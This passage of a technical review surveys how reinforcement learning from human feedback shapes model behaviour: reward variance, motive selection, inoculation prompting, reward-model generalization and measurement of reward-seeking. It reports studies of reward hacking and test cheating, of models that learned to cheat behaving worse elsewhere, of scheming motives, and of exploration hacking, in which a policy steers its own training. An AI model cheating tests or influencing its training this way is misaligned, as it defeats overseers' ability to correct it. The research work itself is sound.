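The first calculation assumes that the probability stays at one in a million until the behaviour appears. In a real network, training on other outputs can raise or lower that probability, because the same weights produce all outputs.

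### Reward variance

Even when good outputs do appear, the policy learns from them only if their scores stand out. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The last expression is half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs sampled independently from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have a reward variance close to zero.

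Their first theorem concerns the time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. If $\bar V$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, then

$$t\ \ge\ C\,\bar V^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on the network, the length of the outputs, the penalty and the size of the improvement. The bound applies whether we measure improvement by the reward model's scores or by the intended goal. In the proof, low variance makes the gradient small, and it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly as training proceeds.

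In the email example, the reward model gave the poor, fair and excellent summaries scores of 0, 1 and 3, with a variance of about 0.28. Another reward model might score them 2.98, 2.99 and 3, and use the rest of its range for garbled text that the policy never writes. This second model also ranks everything correctly, but its variance is about 0.000023, which makes the theorem's minimum training time about 23 times as long.

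A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, improvement can take arbitrarily long with a perfectly accurate reward model, but take time at most proportional to $1/\pi(y)$ with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. Here $\pi(y)$ is the starting probability of some good output $y$. The inaccurate model is fast because it scores $y$ far above everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each output. Under the same assumptions, a third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

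To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of these six and ArmoRM, with all scores on a common scale.

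| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), a policy trained with a learned reward model scored higher on ArmoRM than one trained with ArmoRM itself. Across the six reward models, variance correlated with true improvement after one epoch at 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and overall accuracy correlated at 0.94. Six models are too few for precise correlations, and including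 the squeezed model lowers the correlation for accuracy.

Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and sometimes fell. In another experiment, with public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to about 3 billion, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its scores the most, but true quality didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

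Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one raises their variance, but in preliminary tests this didn't change the pattern. Razin and colleagues suggest that the scaling also magnifies the noise in the gradient.

### Equal scores and mediocre outputs

The extreme case of low variance in GRPO is a group of outputs that all get the same score. GRPO measures each score against the group's average, so every advantage is then zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this tends to happen on the hardest problems, where every output fails, even though the policy most needs to learn from those problems. It also happens when every output succeeds.

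If each output succeeds with probability $p$, the share of groups of size $G$ that contain both successes and failures, and so contribute to training, is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. With $G=16$, that is nearly all groups at $p=0.5$, but only 15% at $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$, and 1.6% at $p=0.001$. A policy therefore learns little from prompts on which it almost always fails or almost always succeeds, regardless of the goal it pursues when it succeeds.

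On a shuffled question where option A is wrong, a model that nearly always picks A will usually get a zero for every output in the group, and so learn nothing from them. This may help explain why the habit of choosing A was hard to remove in the maths experiment.

A policy can also get stuck on outputs that are merely decent. Shang and colleagues show that in a simple policy with a separate weight for each output, each weight changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. In the email example, the fair summary's weight therefore initially grows about seven times as fast as the excellent summary's.

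Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output is rare enough at the start, this effect can delay learning arbitrarily long. In their simulations, the best output scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy moved almost entirely to the mediocre output and stalled there. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. A proxy goal that works on most prompts could delay learning of the intended goal in the same way, even though an accurate reward model scores the intended goal higher.

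The same analysis shows that a reward model's accuracy on rare outputs can have little effect on the trained policy. If two reward models disagree only about outputs that are improbable enough at the start of training, they produce nearly the same policy, even with exact gradients that take every output into account. The threshold for "improbable enough" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

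### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If training can only reinforce what a policy samples, it might make a language model more reliable without giving it new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$ than its trained version.

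In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. A base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's successes, because the researchers read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same on a small scale. Its base model could solve all 29 problems that training had seemed to fix when given 64 attempts at each.

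In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a model with PPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target and a program can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The loss came mostly from the model no longer starting the other solutions. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of a neglected solution, its completion rate rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Policy gradients reinforce a solution in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so a small early lead can grow until the alternatives disappear from the samples.

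Other researchers have trained models past the base model's limits. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen it before. Qwen3-4B solved none of their 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, for about 100 steps, before returning to all-or-nothing scores. For around 450 more steps, the model solved under 1% of problems. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved every test problem.

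Partial credit doesn't always help. When Shang and colleagues gave a model half a point for each of two instructions it followed, the model sometimes learned only the one it already followed more often. Rewarding it only when it followed both let it learn both. Partial credit seems most useful when the samples contain no full successes, and it can be harmful when they contain some but far fewer than partial ones.

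Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they showed the model worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the base models' after this training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below.

What reinforcement learning can teach also depends on the starting model and the task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, but slightly lowered it when the model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models could learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning if they already had the separate skills. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent's best score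 in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect on questions that need one search to inform the next. The trained agent could solve 81 of 100 and the base model 77, a difference small enough to be chance.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A test with 128 attempts per problem can easily miss an ability that succeeds once in 100,000 tries. Sun and colleagues' training sampled 768 outputs at every step, so a long run could find and reinforce such an ability, which would then appear new. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related limit. Within its framework, any algorithm that learns about a language model by sampling from it has a minimum running time that depends on how well the base model already covers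 good outputs. The successful methods raise that coverage during training through partial credit, demonstrations or practice on component skills, and accurate scores can then be used to reinforce the good outputs.

### When two motives earn the same score

Developers can see when a policy never solves a problem, but they can't as easily see which motives are present in its samples. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* separates exploring actions (what the model does) from exploring motives (why it does it), and argues that rewards constrain motives even less than they constrain actions.

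In 2026 the research group Geodesic published toy models of how training chooses between such motives. The policy acts on option $i$ with probability $\pi_i=e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, and the policy gradient changes each weight at the rate

$$\dot\theta_i=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is now the policy's expected reward. If options 1 and 2 earn the same top reward $r$ and some other option earns less, then

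$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\dot\theta_1-\dot\theta_2=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-\bar r).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever option 1 is more common, so option 1's lead keeps growing. This happens even though neither option is better, because training reinforces the common one more often.

Suppose a policy fails at a task 90% of the time. When it succeeds, it acts on one of two motives, both of which always earn full reward. Solving the equations gives each motive's share of all attempts once the policy succeeds 99% of the time.

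| Motive 1 at the start | Motive 2 at the start | Motive 1 at 99% success | Motive 2 at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 4.9% | 59% | 40% |
| 5.5% | 4.5% | 82% | 17% |
| 6% | 4% | 91% | 8% |
| 9% | 1% | 99% | 0.4% |

The growing lead comes from the learning algorithm rather than the objective. The best KL-regularized policy would keep two equally scored motives in their original proportions, so a 6-to-4 split would remain 6 to 4. In the two-rule coin game, which had no failing option, equal scores left the policy unchanged.

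Chance also matters. When Geodesic simulated training on small batches with two equally likely options, individual runs drifted towards one or the other, depending on what the policy happened to sample early on. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the spread between runs.

Geodesic's model of motives has an ineffective pattern and two others, "aligned" and "misaligned", that behave identically in training. Developers see the success rate rise along the same curve whichever of those two starts out more common. In new situations the misaligned pattern fails, and only the runs that began with more of the aligned pattern turn out well.

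If two options score differently, a policy that initially favours the lower-scoring one may take longer to learn the other, but it eventually will, at least in this model with exact gradients. In one simulation, honest work earned 0.8 on average because the policy could do only 80% of the tasks, while cheating earned 1. A policy that rarely cheated at first learned honest work, then switched to cheating with longer training. An accurate reward model would score honest work above cheating, so longer training would favour honest work. But when two motives lead to equally good work, its scores don't favour either motive.

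Geodesic warns that these toy models aren't evidence that language models behave this way. The models cover one task with a few options, and other ways of representing a policy might give different results. Real motives may also not earn exactly the same reward. With an accurate reward model, a scheming motive that occasionally makes the policy defect will earn slightly less than a sincere one, as long as some of the defections happen in training. The sincere motive could then gain ground even if it starts out weaker.

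### Inoculation prompting

If the motive behind a rewarded action affects what training reinforces, developers could try to change the motive without changing the behaviour. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that requests or permits an unwanted behaviour, then removing it at deployment. Cheating unprompted may teach a model to be dishonest, but a model that cheats because the prompt allows it may learn to follow instructions instead.

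Tan and colleagues named the method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In a toy case, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a mathematical explanation. Suppose training pushes some trait to the level $T^*$ that the scores favour, and the model with the added instruction already shows the trait at level $T_0$. Training then only has to change the trait by $T^*-T_0$, which is zero if the instruction brings out the trait fully. This predicts that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly give better protection, and they generally did, though Anthropic describes the correlation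 as noisy.

Most of these experiments train models on bad behaviour, through reward or imitation, so they don't involve an accurate grader. They are still relevant to motives, because they keep the trained behaviour the same and change the reason for it.

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) ran such a test with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. They also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations, such as one where the model could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Their combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Other models got a prompt saying that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They cheated too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models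 that never learned to cheat.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same protection in 2025, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a 2026 replication. The method has also worked in fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the reassuring belief in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a helpful way to expose faults. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than with no inoculation. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical stances, a link the model had not made before, did shape what it learned. Jose and Stastny conclude that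 such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. If so, the views a model expresses before reinforcement learning are a poor guide to which of its motives the rewards will strengthen.

### Where inoculation fails

Inoculated models may keep the unwanted trait and show it only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code sometimes did too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried a related method that marks training prompts with an invented word for quarantine. The misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when that word appeared in the test prompt. Negated versions of the training prompt often brought out the bad behaviour too.

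A possible explanation is that the model has learned to misbehave whenever it sees the training prompt, and its motives are otherwise unchanged. Riché and Warncke (2026) show in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that researchers can mistake this for real inoculation, because removing the instruction also makes the test prompts unlike the training ones. Rewording the instruction during training makes the model less dependent on one phrase, but they found that it often also weakened the suppression of bad traits.

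This can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments that cut misaligned answers to 0.2–0.3%, instructions that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo instructions, and some protection remained when the instruction was present at test time. Both mechanisms may contribute, in proportions that depend on the setting.

Inoculation also requires developers to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent and to find the training examples that show it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that models learned more of the unwanted trait when some of those examples lacked the instruction. Anthropic adds that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models trained this way rarely learned to correct a user's false claim, because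 the method suppressed agreement without teaching a better behaviour to replace it.

### A policy that influences its own samples

The scores can reinforce only what the policy samples, so a capable policy that recognised it was in training could influence the result. It might avoid trying behaviour that training would strengthen, or succeed at its tasks while expressing its existing motives in its reasoning. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* discusses this possibility, usually called exploration hacking, and cites research finding that leading reasoning models already meet some of the requirements for it.

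A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would still score only the outputs the policy produced. Developers could add outputs from another source, as Cai and colleagues did with their teacher's solutions. The policy would then have examples it hadn't produced, but it would learn from them by imitation, and they would show good behaviour without determining the motive behind it.

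## Whether the reward model stays right where the policy goes wrong

If a reward model still ranks outputs correctly on new inputs where the policy misbehaves, developers can use it after training ends to catch bad outputs, choose better ones or train the policy further on those inputs. An accurate reward model meets this condition by definition, but real reward models are neural networks trained on limited data, and they can generalize wrongly too.

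### A test with frozen models

Researchers can test this by freezing both models and giving the policy inputs unlike those in its training, such as questions with shuffled options. For each input they need two outputs, one that serves the intended goal and one that serves the suspected proxy. The policy writes one, and the other can come from more samples of the policy, a person or another model. The reward model ranks the pair. People then judge which output is better without seeing the reward model's scores, or researchers check the outputs against an answer key.

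Freezing both models matters because a policy that kept training would start to learn from the scores, and a reward model that kept learning from people might be right only because of the new feedback. Including the policy's own outputs also matters, because Razin and colleagues found that reward models that ranked other models' outputs well, but the policy's own outputs badly, were ineffective for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

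The table shows invented results for 1,000 shifted prompts.

| | Reward model prefers the better output | Reward model prefers the worse output |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gave the better output | 620 | 80 |
| Policy gave the worse output | 210 | 90 |

In 620 cases, both models are right. In 210, the reward model scores the better output higher but the policy doesn't produce it, so the policy can fail even where the reward model is accurate. In 90, both are wrong, and further training on these prompts with this reward model would reinforce the bad outputs. In the remaining 80, the policy is right and the reward model is wrong, so the policy has generalized better than the model used to train it.

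Suppose the system shows users whichever output the reward model prefers. It then gives the better output 830 times instead of 700, because reranking replaces a worse output with the better one 210 times and does the reverse 80 times. In the 210 improved cases, the reward model could judge something that the policy had failed to learn. If the better outputs came from the policy's own samples, the policy was able to write them, so its failure suggests goal misgeneralization rather than incompetence. If a person wrote them, the policy may have lacked the skill.

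In the table, the reward model's overall accuracy is 83%, but it is only 70% on the 300 prompts where the policy failed. A reward model could also reach 83% overall by ranking all 700 of the policy's successes correctly but only 130 of its 300 failures, which is worse than chance. If the two models' mistakes in the table were independent, they would have failed together on about 51 prompts instead of 90. Shared mistakes are plausible because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same language model.

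In the maths experiment, about 310 of Llama 3.1-8B's answers to 1,000 shuffled questions would have fallen in the upper left cell and 690 in the lower left. The right-hand column would have been empty because the grader was an answer key. With a learned reward model, nobody knows in advance how many answers will fall in that column.

### The actor and the critic in CoinRun

In an early experiment of this kind, Langosco and colleagues compared two networks that PPO had trained on the same reward, the policy (or actor) and the critic. To study what the critic had learned in CoinRun, they ran it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

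In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, although the actor ran through it every time. Only the coin earned any reward, so a single training run with correct rewards had produced two different proxies, moving right for the actor and the wall for the critic.

The critic was wrong about the coin, so this is not a case of a reward model staying right. A critic also differs from a reward model in that it estimates the reward one particular policy will go on to collect. If that policy is about to run past a coin and never come back, even a perfect critic predicts little reward, but an accurate reward model would still rank taking the coin above running past it. In CoinRun, the accurate reward came from the game's own rule, which no network had to learn.

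Langosco and colleagues conclude only that actors and critics have different inductive biases, so an actor might misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values. The design of a critic also affects how well it generalizes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a generative critic, a language model that generates its evaluation, with a conventional one. The generative critic's error was modestly lower on familiar maths problems and more than 50% lower on harder competition problems.

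### Implicit and explicit reward models

Language models allow a closer comparison because the same model can serve as a policy or as a scorer. By Rafailov and colleagues' formula, a policy's own probabilities define an implicit score for every output, which is higher the more the policy has raised that output's probability above the reference policy's. An explicit reward model instead takes the network's internal representation of the prompt and output, a list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, and multiplies it by learned weights $u$:

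$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss, but the implicit kind usually ranks new outputs less accurately. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause.

Their explanation comes from following a single training step on a preferred output $y^{+}$ and a rejected output $y^{-}$. If only the weights $u$ change, the explicit score of some other output changes by

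$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\,h^{+}-h^{-}\big\rangle,$$

where $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The new output's score rises if its representation is more like that of the preferred output than that of the rejected one. These representations largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer gains along with the original.

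The implicit score depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others, since probabilities must sum to 1, and this can lower the score of a paraphrase. In a simplified setting with fixed representations and one-token outputs, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never does better than chance on tokens it hasn't trained on. An explicit reward model can rank those tokens correctly if the representations separate good outputs from bad.

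One test used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Explicit and implicit reward models were both trained to prefer four responses that agreed over four that disagreed. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones almost always preferred disagreement and were right only about 2% of the time.

Results on ordinary data were less extreme. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

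| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit models were about ten percentage points better on maths and code. After training on maths, both kinds were close to guessing on chat and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit models did better under some shifts.

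An earlier study had found a more consistent advantage for explicit models. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on three preference datasets, using three language models. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on data like the training data and over 90% on data from other sources, where the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. After two more rounds of training in which a reward model ranked new outputs, a policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's rankings, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's. Lin and colleagues focused on chat, instructions and summaries, which may be why they did not find the reversal on maths and code.

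The paraphrase experiment comes close to showing a scorer that stays right where a policy goes wrong, since the implicit scores are the policy's own probabilities. But these policies learned directly from comparisons and were not trained on a reward model's scores. The experiment also measured how the policies ranked responses they were given, which may differ from what they would write.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

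The 2018 proposal for reward modeling by Leike and colleagues rested partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Their example was finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start (a Hamiltonian cycle). This can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is about as hard as giving one unless the user also wants an explanation.

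*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap between checking answers and finding them to the computation that search requires, because anyone who can check answers can also find one by proposing candidates until one passes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, in which a model can pick a name out of a list but can't recall it unaided.

If judging responses is easier than producing them, a reward model might learn more from the same data than a policy does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) investigates this while asking why developers train a reward model at all. In theory, doing so shouldn't help, because a reward model can't contain more information than the human comparisons it learned from. If the two kinds of model can represent the same scoring functions and training is perfect, learning directly from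 the comparisons gives the same policy as using a reward model.

In practice, training a reward model first did help, compared with training the policy directly on human comparisons. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts both ways, using the same starting model, comparisons and algorithm. In the reward model version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt and was then trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. This improved even a policy that had already been trained directly on the human comparisons, so the reward model had learned something from the data that the policy had not. However, the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment didn't test a shift in inputs.

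Swamy and colleagues tested generalization by comparing an explicit reward model with two implicit ones. The explicit model was the most accurate on held-out human comparisons. It also picked better summaries than the implicit models did from samples written by newer policies, whose outputs differed from those in the comparisons. As the number of samples grew, the three models ranked in the same order on this second test as on the first. The explicit model's advantage on unfamiliar outputs may therefore be the same advantage it had on familiar ones.

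Swamy and colleagues explain that advantage by the relative simplicity of judging. A reward model scores a finished text, while a policy has to choose each token in view of everything that could follow. With the reference policy left out and $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the next token $a$, after the text so far $s$, a probability of

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\sum_{y\text{ continuing }(s,a)}e^{r(y)}.$$

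The policy has to fit this sum over every possible continuation, even if $r$ is simple. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will get closer to the truth than a policy trained on the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward model.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than producing. When the researchers cut the summaries to two words, which makes producing them much simpler, the reward model route improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. They also made judging harder by scoring summaries on their word overlap with a reference summary. Anyone who could score accurately would need to know the reference, and could then copy it. The reward model route gave no improvement in this test. On ordinary summaries, its advantage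 stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of data.

These are good tests because most of the rival explanations don't predict their results. The results support the claim that judging can be easier to learn than producing, though only on one task with fairly small models. According to Razin and colleagues, these results don't explain the difference between implicit and explicit reward models. When the researchers trained both kinds to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit models 98.0%, but the implicit models could not generate a single correct cycle. A model can therefore learn to judge answers through its own probabilities without learning to produce correct ones.

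The difficulty of producing a good answer or action also explains little about goal misgeneralization, because a policy that misgeneralizes is by definition capable of doing the right thing. The coin agent could reach coins, and some of the maths models worked out the right number before choosing A. Picking one of four letters is also close to the exception Leike and colleagues named, since judging the choice takes about as much mathematics as making it.

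A reward model could instead stay right because it has trained on more varied data than the policy. Swamy and colleagues observe that the best public reward models do learn from a wide range of comparisons. They use a maze to illustrate why learning can be easier for a reward model. It needs only some examples that favor routes reaching the goal without crossing walls over all other routes, whereas a policy needs to learn which way to turn in every cell. But if the goal were in the same corner in all those examples, the reward model could learn to reward reaching that corner, just as the policy could learn to go there.

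### Reward models also fail on unfamiliar inputs

Leike and colleagues expected distribution shift to be a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. Recent tests show at least that it is severe for reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance. The accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning.

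One reward model relied partly on a proxy much like "choose A" when judging RewardBench's maths problems. In these problems, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced the model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Razin and colleagues' explicit models scored their 98.8% in maths on these same problems, so formatting may have helped them too.

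Training can reduce this weakness but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy on difficult chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. On reasoning, the loss fell only from 20.7 to 15.8 points. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found similar fragility in a wider group, where 21 of 26 reward models failed its tests of controlled and stylistic changes.

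Reinforcement learning moves the policy's outputs away from those in the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if the reward model can't match human judgment everywhere, even unlimited comparisons of outputs like those in that data may not lead to the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an example of a policy declining in this way, falling from a quality rating of 803 to 501 by step 460 when trained against a fixed judge.

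*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions using rubric scores, which check an answer against written criteria. The policy's true quality on a harder set of health questions rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its rubric score kept rising to 72%. Such cases would fall in the lower right cell of the two-by-two table, where the policy and the grader both fail.

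A reward model's judgments can also transfer to a policy that was not used to produce its training data. *AgentRM* (2025) trained a reward model only on situations that an 8-billion-parameter agent had reached, then used it to guide other agents. It improved a 70-billion-parameter agent's performance by 12.6 points. But the larger agent had not been trained with this reward model, so the result doesn't show a policy departing from its own reward model.

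In a more direct check, the company FuturixAI tested its own judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a language model to estimate the probability that a maths answer was correct, without giving it the answer key, and used that probability as the reward. Training raised the policy's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with the answer key. On 25,600 of the policy's own samples, the judge's probabilities were off by an average of about 7 percentage points, half the error of a simpler judge built from the same language model.

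But on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Its errors were concentrated where the policy was weakest, as in the invented table. This may be because harder problems are also harder to judge, and there is no evidence that this policy was pursuing a proxy.

Most studies of robustness don't record what a policy does on the altered inputs, so they show that real reward models usually make some errors, but not whether those errors occur where the policy goes wrong. A reward model that scores answers incorrectly because of quotation marks might still give a low score to an answer that follows the wrong goal.

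### The full pattern in a large language model

No published study appears to have shown the full pattern in a large language model. Such a study would have to show that independent judges find a learned reward model accurate on shifted inputs, and that a policy trained on its scores competently pursues a different goal on the same inputs.

The maths experiment by Mishra and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the reward model stays right where the policy goes wrong, but its grader only compared a letter with an answer key, so the grader did not have to generalize.

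Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a starker split in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by deliberately building a model that would fail. They first trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The resulting model acted as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

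The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on identical questions labelled B. The same pattern appeared in other models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The answer check would have scored every refusal as a failure, so the grader was still correct on the questions the policy got wrong. Because the questions were identical, the researchers attribute the failure to the character the model adopted, not to lost ability. However, the grader was again an answer check, and the researchers had put both characters into the model themselves. They present the result as proof that such failures are possible, not as a model of how they arise naturally.

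The missing experiment could combine parts of these studies. Researchers could train a reward model on varied maths questions, then use its scores to train a policy on questions whose answer is always A. They could then shuffle the options and fill in the two-by-two table. The reward model's training data would need shuffled questions, because otherwise it could also learn to score option A higher.

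## Whether trained language models aim at the grader

When the grader is right, a model that aims to complete the task and one that aims for the grader's approval act alike, so we can't tell them apart by their ordinary behaviour. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, warn that even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could go wrong where nobody is grading or where grading can't influence it.

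A model's written reasoning is only slightly helpful for telling whether it aims at the grader. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. The wording can also be ambiguous. In one transcript OpenAI published, a model sets out to maximize its reward but uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

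### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree. The more a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking it is. They measure this by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

The easiest way to change a model's belief about what the grader prefers would be to state the preference in the prompt, but capable models may treat this as a test. When the researchers tried it on GPT-5.5, the model's coding style moved towards the stated preference by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When they added one line labelling the task "subtle_bug", the model instead moved slightly away from the preference, by 9 and 5 points.

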